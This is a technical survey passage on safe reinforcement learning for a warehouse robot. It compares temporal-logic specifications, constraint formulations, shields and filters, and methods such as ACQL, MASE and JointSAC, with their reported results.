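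For a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step H adds at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this falls below 0.01 after 917 steps, so a learner can ignore later rewards. An LTL formula gives each trajectory a score of either 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 must be equal. A formula is therefore uniformly continuous only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trajectory determine its score, which is the definition of finite-horizon.

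The 2023 result covers reward machines, which are automata that give a reward on each transition, with later rewards discounted. For the order rule, the machine could subtract 100 whenever the robot enters the food area contaminated. A learner can come close to the best policy for this machine in any environment. But with γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a violation 15 minutes into the shift lowers the discounted total by only about 0.01, so the best policy for the machine may break the order rule.

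Another type of guarantee is that learning converges to the best policy in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) concerns this guarantee, called asymptotic optimality, for rules about reaching a state. In the lift, a learner that keeps trying both buttons forever will eventually identify them, but nobody knows in advance when.

### Scoring how well a robot keeps a rule

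An LTL rule against touching people treats a robot that passes 1 cm from a person the same as one that passes 3 m away. Signal temporal logic (STL) can set limits on real-valued measurements, such as distance and speed, over specific time intervals. For example, □₍₀,₆₀₎(d ≥ 0.5) means that the distance d to the nearest person must stay at least 0.5 m for the next 60 seconds.

STL also assigns each trajectory a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it violates the rule, as Manganaris and colleagues explain in their survey. For the requirement d ≥ 0.5, the robustness at a given moment is d − 0.5. "Always" takes the smallest of these values over the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. If the robot's closest approach in those 60 seconds is 0.7 m, the robustness is 0.2 m, and if it is 0.4 m, the robustness is −0.1 m.

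Joining two rules with "and" gives the smaller of their two values, so the units matter. If one rule is measured in metres and the other in percentage points of battery charge, the engineer has to decide how to compare them.

Such a score gives a learner more information than a yes or no, because it also shows whether a failed attempt came close. If all the intervals are finite, the verdict is certain after a fixed time, so the rule is finite-horizon.

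### Learning with an automaton and a safety limit

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) splits a rule into what the robot must avoid and what it must reach. Its algorithm, ACQL, translates an STL formula into a Büchi automaton and finds the states from which the automaton can never accept. The robot must avoid every event that would lead to one of these states. For the order rule, the robot must stay out of the food area while the automaton is in the contaminated state, but has no restriction in the clean state. The events on the remaining transitions become subgoals, such as "reach the charger".

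The robot earns a reward only when the automaton reaches an accepting state, which rarely happens early in training. ACQL therefore uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the robot ended up.

For safety, a second network predicts the smallest robustness over the rest of the trajectory, much as in reachability analysis. The policy chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those whose predicted smallest robustness is above 0. However, the constraint applies to the expected smallest robustness. If nine trajectories out of ten have a smallest robustness of 0.5 and the tenth has −1, the average is 0.35, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though it breaks the rule 10% of the time.

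Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL in simulation on a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. They trained five policies per task for 5 million steps and ran each for 16 episodes. On the three tasks with a safety rule, it had these success rates:

| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and always avoid an area | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Avoid an area until reaching one goal, then reach another | 60% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
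| Keep visiting two goals and always avoid an area | 62.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

Neither of the two earlier methods in the comparison exceeded 15% on any of these tasks. One ended the episode after a violation, and the other subtracted a large penalty.

The 60% is an average over five policies, and its standard deviation of 54.8 points is possible only if three of them succeeded in every episode and two in none. For the last task, a run counted as a success if the robot stayed safe and completed one full loop within 1,000 steps, which is weak evidence that it would continue forever.

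Success depended heavily on both main components. Without hindsight experience replay, average success on the tasks other than the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. Replacing the smallest robustness with a limit on the discounted sum of costs reduced success on the safety tasks from 75.4% to 4.6%. A policy for a robot arm in a storage cabinet succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and then worked on the physical arm, though the paper gives no success rate for the hardware.

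The convergence proof assumes finitely many states, and its guarantee holds only in the limit. The method also handles only formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can represent, which excludes, for example, "eventually stay at the charger forever".

### Enforcing deadlines during training

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces STL rules from the first training episode. Its barrier compares the time left with the time needed, like the barrier for a charger deadline, but extends to several targets that may move in unknown ways.

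Suppose the charger is 20 m away and can move at up to 0.1 m/s, and the robot has 60 seconds to reach it. In the worst case, the charger moves 6 m further away in that time. If the robot can drive at 1 m/s but disturbances can slow it by 0.2 m/s, it needs up to 26/0.8 = 32.5 seconds, which leaves 27.5 seconds to spare. With several targets, the method first finds an order in which the robot can reach them all on time. It then changes each action only as much as needed to ensure the robot can still meet the tightest deadline.

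In simulation, the robot learned to monitor a goal area while visiting one of two moving chargers at least once in every 90-step window. It kept this rule in 99.56% of cases during training. A harder rule required it to reach two randomly moving targets within set periods, stay at each for 10 steps, and visit a charger every 110 steps. It kept that rule 95.2% of the time. Both rules reduced the reward because the robot had to leave the goal area to satisfy them.

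Most violations were slightly late arrivals, which occur because the filter relaxes the barrier condition when the robot cannot satisfy it within its speed limit. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the delay, but the bound is proportional to the amount of relaxation, so it does not set a maximum delay in advance.

The method also falls outside the learnability theorem because it assumes knowledge of the environment. It assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction and that the engineer knows bounds on the disturbance and on the targets' speeds. Only the filter, not the learning algorithm, needs a model.

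### Rules that end with the episode

LTLf is a version of LTL for finite trajectories that evaluates a rule when the episode ends. "Eventually reach the goal" then means reaching it before the end of the episode. Other formulas change meaning more. □◇charger requires that at every step, including the last, the robot is at the charger or will be there later. Since no steps follow the last one, the formula only requires the robot to be at the charger when the episode ends. It no longer requires repeated visits, so an engineer who wants regular visits has to write a deadline instead.

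Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add such rules to policies that learn from stored trajectories without new trials. The policies are transformers, the type of network behind language models, and generate a trajectory piece by piece. Training minimises

L = α L_rule + (1 − α) L_data

where L_data measures how badly the network predicts the stored trajectories, and L_rule is −log of the estimated probability that a generated trajectory satisfies the formula. An automaton that works with probabilities makes this estimate, so ordinary gradient methods can improve it.

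On a small grid with bombs, a Decision Transformer without the rule always hit a bomb. Values of α up to 0.4 changed nothing. At 0.6 the agent avoided the bombs but never reached the goal, and at 0.8 it avoided the bombs and reached the goal every time. A Trajectory Transformer improved much less. With only the rule against bombs, the share of its trajectories that hit a bomb fell from 64.7% to 47.0%. With the combined rule, the share that reached the goal safely rose from 1.8% to 4.7%, while the share that hit a bomb hardly changed.

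This method uses the formula as a penalty during training, and nothing blocks an unsafe action afterwards. The right α also varied by network and by rule, as with fixed penalties on cost. However, LTLf can express goals as well as prohibitions, and the method needs no model of the environment.

### Rules that the agent has not seen before

A warehouse might change its rules every week, and training a new policy each time would be slow. Some methods therefore train one policy that takes the rules as an input, written as a formula. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five such methods in 19 versions of navigation and robot-arm environments. The table gives results for simulated robots that move between coloured zones.

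| Method | Success, familiar formulas | Success, new formulas | Violations, recurring visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | Not tested |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 46% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | Not tested |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 34% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 4% |

The new formulas were outside the range used in training, with longer or differently structured sequences of subgoals. The last column covers rules that require the robot to keep visiting two zones and never enter two others. These runs also end after a fixed number of steps, so they can reveal violations but cannot confirm that the robot would keep returning forever.

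GenZ-LTL, an earlier method by Guo and colleagues, works on one subgoal at a time and treats the safety rule as a hard constraint. GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL instead use a threshold to decide which actions are too risky, and the right threshold can vary from rule to rule. Even GenZ-LTL succeeded less often as rules became longer and had more areas to avoid.

Performance fell further with several robots. When all the robots had to be in the same zones at the same time, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69% of episodes, DeepLTL in 51% and GCRL-LTL in 44%. These policies were trained to control a single robot, and the tests did not account for collisions between robots.

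### From sentences to formulas

All these methods assume that the formula is correct. Language models can write formulas from ordinary sentences, but their measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) reports near-perfect results on existing benchmarks, but translation systems had more trouble connecting the words to facts in a particular environment, such as working out which cells make up "the food area".

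On the harder test in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), the paper's own system wrote grammatically correct formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. General language models given five examples reached about 13% to 15%, though these were 2024 models. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as formulas became larger, had more nested time operators or needed bigger automata. Sentence length had a less consistent effect.

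Newer results are better but still contain systematic errors. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models translated most requirements well after seeing a few examples. But they often reversed the "if-then" in one requirement. In another, which allowed only the caller to talk and everyone else only to listen, they often left out either the caller or the listeners.

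Reversing the arrow in the order rule would give

□((¬food W wash) → (chem ∧ ¬wash)).

This formula is grammatical, but a robot that stays parked in the hall violates it, because the robot keeps out of the food area without handling chemicals. An engineer can catch such errors by testing the formula on short trajectories already known to satisfy or break the rule. English and Walker's benchmark includes sample trajectories for this purpose. For the order rule, the formula should accept the parked robot's trajectory and reject one that goes straight from the chemicals to the food area.

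## Is one formulation general enough to replace the others?

The robot's six requirements have so far needed limits on averages, limits on probability, budgets, barriers and automata. If one form could replace all the others, a single algorithm could handle every requirement. Wachi and colleagues claim in their 2024 survey that two forms come close. Both limit the cost of each step separately, and the limit can change over time.

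### Seven formulations

In the table, c is a cost between 0 and 1, U is the set of unsafe states, h is the step number, and ξ is the limit. The last column gives the number of entries in the survey's list of representative methods.

| Formulation | Condition | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | E[Σ γʰ c(s_h, a_h)] ≤ ξ | 23 |
| Unsafe visits | E[number of steps in U, discounted] ≤ ξ | 4 |
| Chance constraint | P(s_h ∈ U for at least one h) ≤ ξ | 4 |
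| Average step limits | E[c(s_h, a_h)] ≤ ξ_h for every h | 4 |
| Almost-sure total | P(Σ γʰ c(s_h, a_h) ≤ ξ) = 1 | 2 |
| Constant step limit | P(c(s_h, a_h) ≤ ξ) = 1 for every h | 8 |
| Almost-sure step limits | P(c(s_h, a_h) ≤ ξ_h) = 1 for every h | 2 |

Four of the robot's requirements fit directly into the seven formulations. The average limit is an average total, the probability limit is a chance constraint, the shift budget is an almost-sure total, and the collision ban is a constant step limit of 0 on a cost of 1 per collision. The order rule fits only if the state records whether the robot is contaminated. The recurring duty fits none of the seven, and the survey doesn't include formal languages such as LTL in its comparison.

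### What counts as a replacement

Wachi and colleagues call one formulation transformable into another if every constraint of the first kind has a counterpart of the second kind that allows exactly the same policies.

An approximation of a constraint, like the union bound, is conservative if every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the original constraint. If every action has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0, no policy satisfies the constraint, so it conservatively approximates every other constraint but is useless. The practical value of an approximation depends on how many good policies still satisfy it.

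The survey proves three theorems:

1. Average totals and unsafe visits are transformable into average step limits.
2. Average step limits are a conservative approximation of chance constraints.
3. Almost-sure totals and constant step limits are transformable into almost-sure step limits.

On this basis, the survey presents average step limits as the most general form for averages and almost-sure step limits as the most general form for guarantees. It also describes algorithms for these two forms as promising, because a limit on one step is easier to handle than a limit on a total.

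### Two steps and a budget of 1

A problem with two decisions is enough to test the claim. At each decision, an agent can spend, which costs 1, or save, which costs 0, and its total cost must not exceed 1. Both first choices lead to the same second state.

The agent may spend at the first step only, at the second step only, or not at all. Suppose we try to express this with a fixed limit for each step, ξ₁ and ξ₂. ξ₁ must be at least 1 to admit the policy that spends at the first step, and ξ₂ must be at least 1 to admit the policy that spends at the second. A policy that spends at both steps then also satisfies both limits.

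The definition of "transformable" allows a new cost function as well as new limits, but this doesn't help. Whatever the costs are, each check depends only on the decision made at its own step, so if spending passes a check under one policy, it passes that check under every policy. The argument also applies to average step limits, because a deterministic policy's average cost at each of these steps is the same as its cost.

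A fixed schedule of step limits that allows only safe policies also excludes some safe ones. Let p and q be the probabilities that a randomised policy spends at the first and second step. The limit on the average total allows every pair with p + q ≤ 1, and these pairs form a triangle. Step limits restrict p and q separately, so the pairs they allow always form a rectangle. The engineer can choose a rectangle inside the triangle, such as p ≤ 0.7 and q ≤ 0.3, but this excludes the safe policy that always spends at the second step.

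Fixed step limits can therefore divide a budget in advance, but they cannot let the agent decide when to use it. For the shift budget, where each second in the aisle uses 1 unit of the budget, they schedule at most 300 seconds in which the robot may be there. At any other time the robot has to stay out, even if it finds the aisle empty.

The second theorem still holds in this test because it guarantees only an approximation. If the permitted probabilities of being in U at each step add up to at most 0.001, the chance of a fall stays within the limit by the union bound.

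### Thresholds that move with the policy

The survey defines the thresholds as fixed numbers that belong to the constraint, but in its proofs they depend on the history or the policy. If the total must stay within budget almost surely, the threshold at each step is the budget left at that moment. If only the average total must stay within budget, the threshold is the expected budget left under the policy being evaluated.

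In the two-step problem, the proofs set these thresholds:

| Policy | First threshold | Second threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save, save | 1 | 1 | Admitted |
| Spend, save | 1 | 0 | Admitted |
| Save, spend | 1 | 1 | Admitted |
| Spend, spend | 1 | 0 | Rejected at the second step |

All four verdicts are correct, but the policies were not subject to the same constraint. The first and third theorems are false if they are read strictly, with fixed numbers.

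If thresholds may depend on the policy, the first theorem is true but nearly trivial. An engineer could give every action a cost of 1, then set the thresholds to 1 for the policies to be admitted and to 0 for the rest. Step limits could then express any set of policies. They could even express the probability limit exactly, although the survey claims only an approximation for it.

An algorithm can still use the equation behind the first theorem to check a given policy. The policy's average total cost stays within the limit exactly when, at every step, its expected cost is no greater than its expected remaining budget. But the engineer can't write down the thresholds before knowing the policy.

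Thresholds that depend on the history are easier to handle, because the agent can compute its remaining budget from the costs it has already incurred, whatever policy it follows.

### Putting the budget in the state

The counterexample no longer works if the state includes the remaining budget, because the second state then splits into "1 left" and "0 left". The engineer defines a new cost, which is 1 if an action costs more than the remaining budget and 0 otherwise, and sets its limit to 0 at every step. This forbids spending in "0 left" and allows it in "1 left". The new cost and its constant limit together express the almost-sure constraint on total cost exactly.

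Checking the agent's actual remaining budget would be wrong when the limit applies to the average total. Suppose the agent tosses a coin, then uses two units of its budget, one at a time, on heads and none on tails. Its average total is 1, which is allowed, but the check would stop it from using the second unit after heads.

Memory offers another way to express a limit on the average total cost as a step limit. The state records the total so far, and the agent receives zero cost until the last step, when it receives the whole total. Limiting the average cost of the last step is then equivalent to the original limit, though the engineer may have to rescale the total to keep it between 0 and 1. Although this is formally a step limit, it is no easier to handle than a limit on the total, and the agent receives no cost signal until the episode ends.

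With memory, the claim also works in the other direction. In episodes of fixed length without discounting, the CMDP, with its limits on average totals, can express all the other formulations. Unsafe visits are already an average total with a cost of 1 per unsafe step. The remaining five need these changes:

| Formulation | Added to the state | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | Whether the agent has already failed | 1 at the first unsafe step | ξ |
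| Average step limits | The step number | A separate cost for each step h | ξ_h for each cost |
| Almost-sure total | The remaining budget | 1 for overspending | 0 |
| Constant step limit | Nothing | 1 if c exceeds ξ | 0 |
| Almost-sure step limits | The step number | 1 if c exceeds ξ_h | 0 |

The last three rows rule out events with a limit of 0, as a CMDP does for the collision ban.

Generality is a poor reason to prefer step limits, because the most common formulation is just as general once the state contains the right information. A better reason is that an algorithm can check a step limit before each action. A limit of 0 on an expected total expresses the same requirement, but a Lagrangian method can only push the policy towards meeting it.

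### Generalised safe exploration

The idea of using step limits as a common form is older than the survey. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) introduced almost-sure step limits in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* as the "generalized safe exploration" problem. They state that the agent learns each threshold only when it reaches that step, so the threshold can be the remaining budget. On this reading, the proof for almost-sure totals is sound.

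The paper also claims to cover unsafe visits. Its proof replaces the cost of a step with the probability of being in an unsafe state under the current policy, so the cost depends on the policy. But the paper also says that limits on expected total cost are out of scope, and a limit on unsafe visits is one of these. The 2024 survey does not repeat the claim and groups unsafe visits with the averages.

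To solve the problem, the 2023 paper presents an algorithm called MASE. It assumes that the agent can estimate the cost μ of each action together with an error margin Γ, and that all the margins are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. At each step, MASE does the following:

1. It allows only actions for which μ + Γ is within the current threshold. Under a threshold of 0.5, it allows an action with an estimated cost of 0.3 ± 0.1 but not one with 0.3 ± 0.3.
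2. The agent takes one of these actions, observes the cost, and updates the threshold.
3. If no action in the new state passes the test, the agent makes an emergency stop, which ends the episode. The action that led there receives a penalty of k/Γ, where k is a constant and Γ is the smallest margin in the new state.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy. As the cost estimates improve, MASE also recalculates old penalties.

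Early in training, when the margins are wide, many stops are false alarms, so the penalty is small. With k = 1, the penalty is 2 for a margin of 0.5 and 20 for a margin of 0.05.

If the margins are correct, every action that passes the test is within its threshold, and the emergency stop handles states where no action passes. All of training is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

A second proof shows that these precautions need not reduce the reward in the end. It assumes that the best policy always stays below the threshold by some amount ζ. Once every margin is at most ζ/2, an estimate exceeds the true cost by at most ζ/2, and adding the margin raises it by at most another ζ/2, so all the best policy's actions pass the test. If k is also large enough that the penalty for one stop exceeds the total reward an episode can earn, the best policy with penalties is also the best policy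 for the original problem.

The emergency stop is a strong assumption, because it must take the agent from any state straight back to the start. A robot moving at 6 m/s towards a wall 5 m away has no such action. The stop would also rescue a robot in the middle of the aisle with one second of budget left, whereas a real robot would have to drive out. The paper calls the stop a major limitation and suggests learning a policy for returning to the start.

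One version of MASE uses generalised linear models and has guarantees for both safety and reward, but it needs suitable features of the states and actions in advance. A more practical version learns with TRPO, a standard algorithm, and estimates costs with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives error margins for its estimates.

Wachi and colleagues tested the practical version of MASE on two Safety Gym navigation tasks with a budget of 20 and five training runs per method. TRPO, its Lagrangian version and CPO repeatedly exceeded the budget, and Sauté RL exceeded it in some episodes. MASE stayed within it in every episode, including during training. After training, MASE earned less reward than the other methods, which the paper attributes partly to the emergency stops.

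MASE's clean safety record is probably due in large part to ending episodes early. Each step in these tasks has a cost of either 0 or 1, so every action passes the test as long as at least 1 unit of budget is left. MASE intervenes only when less than 1 unit is left, and ending the episode then keeps the total cost within the budget. The safety proof for Gaussian processes also assumes a fairly regular cost function, which for the usual models rules out a cost that jumps between 0 and 1, as it does in these tasks.

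### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compared all 289 ordered pairs of 17 formalisms for specifying objectives, rather than constraints, to look for a most general one. They compared the policy rankings each formalism can express, because a ranking contains more detail than a set of acceptable policies. Cutting a ranking at some level gives such a set, but the set doesn't show which of its members are better. Two formalisms can therefore express different rankings but still describe the same sets of safe policies.

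One of their examples also matters for constraints. An agent alternates between two states, S and T, starting in either with equal probability, and can take action a or b in each. The ranking should place policies that take different actions in the two states above policies that take the same action in both. The label "ab" denotes the policy that takes a in S and b in T.

No ordinary reward function produces this ranking, for much the same reason that none worked at the robot's two crossings. In T, the reward for b must be higher than the reward for a to rank ab above aa, but lower to rank ba above bb.

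LTL can produce the ranking, with the formula

□((a → ○b) ∧ (b → ○a)).

Of the four policies, only ab and ba satisfy it. The paper's version omits the □, which makes no difference for these policies. Another formalism applies a function to the expected total reward. Let b in S and a in T earn 1, and let the other two choices earn −1. Then ba always earns 1 per step, ab always earns −1, and the other two policies average 0. The absolute value of the expected total therefore ranks all four correctly.

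Because this ranking has only two levels, it also defines a set of safe policies, and a single limit on expected cost cannot express that set. Between them, ab and ba make the same choices equally often as aa and bb. For every cost function,

J_c(ab) + J_c(ba) = J_c(aa) + J_c(bb).

A single limit that allows both ab and ba cannot rule out both aa and bb. Two limits are enough for deterministic policies, as they were in the crossings example.

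The other example concerns only rankings. An agent has one state and three actions, a, b and c, which all lead back to it. Always taking a should rank above always taking b, which should rank above always taking c. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 produce this ranking. An LTL formula cannot, because each of these policies produces a single trajectory and the formula is either true or false of it, so at least two of the three policies must tie.

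This doesn't limit a constraint, which only has to separate safe policies from unsafe ones. The formula □¬c admits the first two policies, and □a admits only the first. The difference also disappears in another of the paper's examples, where the objective is to make a certain trajectory at least 50% likely, with no credit for a higher probability. A function that scores each trajectory can't produce that ranking, because it always rewards a higher probability. A constraint can express the requirement by giving that trajectory a score of 1 and requiring an average score of at least 0.5.

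A third result also carries over. Subramani and colleagues show that expected discounted rewards change continuously with the policy, even if a reward machine adds memory. Suppose the robot drives to the charger with probability α each hour and otherwise stays away. It fulfils the recurring duty with probability 1 for every α above 0, but never for α = 0. As α approaches 0, the expected discounted cost approaches its value at 0, so any limit that allows every positive α also allows α = 0. So no limit on discounted cost can express the duty exactly, even with finite memory.

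No practical formulation in the comparison can replace all the others. For example, LTL, reward machines and long-run average reward can each produce rankings that the other two cannot. Some abstract formalisms can express everything that the formalisms below them can, but according to the paper, probably none of these is practical to optimise in general.

These results hold for policies that depend only on the current state. When policies can also depend on the history, rankings based on visit counts become less general. A reward machine can then give different rewards to two policies with the same visit counts, just as a budget counter distinguishes a steady robot from an erratic one.

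### What memory cannot supply

Adding memory works for totals, orders of events and first failures because the history of a single run determines them, but it enlarges the state space. Tracking the shift budget, the order rule and whether the robot has fallen turns each physical state into 1,204 states. Also counting the seconds of the shift would raise this to about 35 million.

An agent with memory still does not know what will happen next. The 2023 paper gives the example of an agent with a threshold of 0.1 in a state where every action has a cost of 0.5. A budget counter would correctly show the 0.1, but the agent can avoid that state only if it knows beforehand which actions lead there. It can learn some of this from experience, but for rules without a time limit, no fixed amount of data is enough in every environment.

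Some requirements compare several runs, so they cannot be checked from one run alone. Suppose the robot carries valuables on half its trips, thieves can see whether it takes the north or the south route, and the route must not reveal the load. A robot that always goes north meets this requirement, and so does one that always goes south. A robot that goes north with valuables and south without them violates it, but each of its trips could also have been made by one of the other two robots. A rule about single trips therefore cannot reject this robot and accept the other two, however much the robot remembers.

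Limits on expected cost can express this requirement. One cost function assigns 1 to a northward trip with valuables and −1 to a northward trip without them, and a second reverses the signs. If both limits are 0, the robot must go north as often with valuables as without them. However, these costs are correct only if half the trips carry valuables. If the share falls to a third, the cost of a northward trip with valuables must change to 2 in the first function and −2 in the second.

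Even this method cannot express a limit on the variance of the total cost, which the survey mentions but leaves out of its comparison. If one robot spends 0 minutes in the aisle every shift and another spends 10, both have a variance of 0. A third robot that tosses a coin at the start of each shift to choose which of them to imitate has a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Under every cost function, its expected cost is the average of theirs, so any limits that allow the first two robots also allow the third. Recording the minutes in the state does not help, because the same averaging still applies. Requiring between 4 and 6 minutes in every shift would exclude the third robot, but it would also exclude the first two.

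## What happens when different methods are given the same requirement?

With enough memory in the state, several formulations can express the same requirement, so the choice between them depends on how well their algorithms work. Researchers test this by running methods from several families on the same task, but the methods may still receive different requirements. In the Safety Gym tests of MASE, for example, the budget was 20 per episode. A Lagrangian method with an average cost of exactly 20 meets its limit, but if its costs are spread evenly around that average, it exceeds 20 in half of its episodes. Counting those episodes as failures judges the method by a limit on every episode, when it was given a limit on the average.

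Methods can also rely on different information and tools. One may use the equations of motion or a reliable emergency controller, while another uses only the costs it records.

### Three filters with one exact model

A filter can handle an unsafe action in at least three ways. It can replace the action with a very safe one, project it onto the nearest safe one, or mask all unsafe actions and let the policy choose among the rest. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* compares all three on a problem small enough to solve exactly.

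A vehicle moves along a line and must stay between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at 1.2, just outside the permitted range. A good safe policy therefore drives towards the right-hand limit and brakes in time. The model divides positions and speeds into 60,379 states and allows nine accelerations. All three filters used this model's viability kernel and the same task values, which came from solving the problem without the safety rule.

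None of the filters let the vehicle leave the permitted range. On average, replacement earned 0.45 less total reward than the best safe policy, while projection and masking each earned 0.30 less. These differences are small, since a single step can earn up to 1. They arise because the task values include rewards from beyond the limit, which the vehicle can never collect, so the policy slightly misranks the safe actions. Replacement loses more, probably because the safest action is often more cautious than necessary.

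### Capping the task value by a safety value

The paper's own method takes safety into account when it computes the task values. It learns two quantities for each state and action. Y(s, a) is the discounted safety value under the current policy, as in reachability analysis, and Q(s, a) is a joint value for task and safety. Leaving out the adversary that the paper includes, the joint value satisfies

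Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, K g(s) } + γ min{ r + E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)], K Y(s, a) }

where r is the reward, g(s) is the present safety margin and K is a positive scaling factor. If both caps are high enough to have no effect, the right-hand side reduces to r + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)], the ordinary equation for the task alone.

Suppose γ is close to 1, so the second term dominates, and K is 100. One action is worth 50 parcels and has a safety value of 1 m. Its cap is 100, so its value stays at 50. Another action is worth 60 parcels but leads to a crash, with a safety value of −0.5 m. Its cap is −50, so the policy rejects it. The policy would still reject it if it were worth more parcels, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a Lagrangian penalty. But K must be large, because with K = 10 the cap on the safe action would be 10, and the learner would undervalue it by 40 parcels.

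The two values depend on each other because Q determines the policy, the policy determines Y, and Y caps Q. A small change in Q can switch the policy to a different action and change Y abruptly. The learner therefore updates Y much faster than Q, so that Y has almost settled before the policy changes again.

For finitely many states, the paper proves convergence to the best safe policy if

K ≥ (2 − γ) R / ((1 − γ) δ)

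where R is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value that any safe policy has in any state of the viability kernel. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, K must be at least 10,100.

The proof also assumes that learning ends up near a safe solution and that every action leaving the viability kernel has a clearly negative safety value. The second assumption can fail, as it did for the robot that was 8.9 m from a wall and needed 9 m to stop. Its discounted safety value was +0.04, although a collision was certain. The result covers only the final policy, because the method has no mechanism for safe exploration.

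In the small vehicle problem, the joint method matched the best safe policy with K = 20,000:

| Method | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Masking | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Joint, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint, K = 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint, K = 1,000 | 5.61 | 11.20 |

With K = 10,000, the joint method remained safe but did worse than all three filters. So when every method has an exact model, simple filters lose little performance, and the joint method does better only if K is large enough.

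### Tests against expected-cost methods

The paper then tests a neural version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated walking and balancing tasks without giving it a model. In three, the robot must not fall. The other eight come from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of tasks that report a cost separately from the reward. These eight reward forward speed but add a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. In all 11, an adversary pushes the robot's body to make it fall or exceed the speed limit.

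The baselines were a replacement filter with a learned safety value and three expected-cost methods: PCPO and Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. PCPO first improves the policy's reward, then projects the policy back towards those that meet the cost limit. The researchers set this limit to 0 for all three expected-cost methods and also trained them against adversaries. Every method therefore nominally received the same requirement, to avoid all violations.

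Each cell below gives the average reward and then the average cost per episode. The averages cover five training runs with 300 test episodes each.

| Task | JointSAC | Replacement filter | PCPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no falls | 3,267; 0.03 | 1,170; 0.00 | 1,374; 0.00 | 1,074; 0.97 | 755; 0.40 |
| Walker, no falls | 2,870; 0.00 | 973; 0.00 | 850; 0.01 | 3,963; 0.25 | 701; 0.27 |
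| Ant, speed limit | 941; 0.00 | 674; 0.05 | −1,510; 0.04 | 113; 0.89 | 1,252; 0.12 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1,783; 0.00 | 986; 0.01 | 453; 0.01 | 2,214; 152.87 | 2,256; 0.15 |
| Walker, speed limit | 1,842; 0.01 | 547; 0.35 | 640; 0.22 | 1,583; 1.56 | 462; 0.76 |

JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 on all 11 tasks. A Lagrangian method earned more reward on five of them, but it also had more violations on four of those. On the fifth, balancing a pendulum, neither JointSAC nor SAC-Lagrangian had any violations, and SAC-Lagrangian's reward was higher by less than one point in 1,000. PCPO earned negative reward on the ant task because the ant walked backwards.

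PPO-Lagrangian's average cost of 152.87 is misleading. The standard deviation across the five runs is 341, which is possible only if one run had about 760 violations per episode and the other four had few.

The replacement filter was nearly as safe as JointSAC on most tasks. Both had an average cost that rounds to 0.00 on seven of the 11 tasks, though the filter's average cost reached 0.35 on its worst task. They differed mainly in reward, which was higher for JointSAC on every task except balancing a pendulum. However, replacement was the weakest of the three filters in the small vehicle problem, and the larger tests didn't include the other two, projection and masking.

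Setting every limit to 0 removes one source of unfairness, but others remain. JointSAC and the filter learn from a safety margin, which measures how close the robot is to a violation. If the speed limit is 2 m/s, the margin is 1 at 1 m/s and 0.1 at 1.9 m/s, whereas the cost is 0 at both speeds. A limit of 0 is also difficult for a Lagrangian method, because its multiplier can never fall. The results therefore show that these expected-cost algorithms perform poorly with a limit of 0, but not how they would perform with a small positive limit or if they were also given the margin.

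The researchers also tuned K separately for each kind of robot, between 200 and 1,200. They chose the largest value that produced neither violations nor unstable training, so they tuned K on the same outcome that the comparison measures. In a separate test, raising K to 2,000 generally increased the reward but made training unstable on the walker.

Even the best of these results would not show that a method meets the warehouse robot's probability limit. An average cost that rounds to 0.00 could include up to seven violations in 1,500 episodes, several times the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000.

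### A shield that learns the dynamics

Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, gives the shield more information than the expected-cost methods. The shield starts with a backup controller and a set of states from which this controller can keep the system safe forever. It lacks the full equations of motion, so it learns a Gaussian process model that predicts the next state along with an error margin.

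Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took the proposed action once and then followed the backup controller for a fixed number of steps (20 by default). It computes an ellipsoid of uncertainty for each predicted state. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe region and the last one also lies within the backup controller's set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

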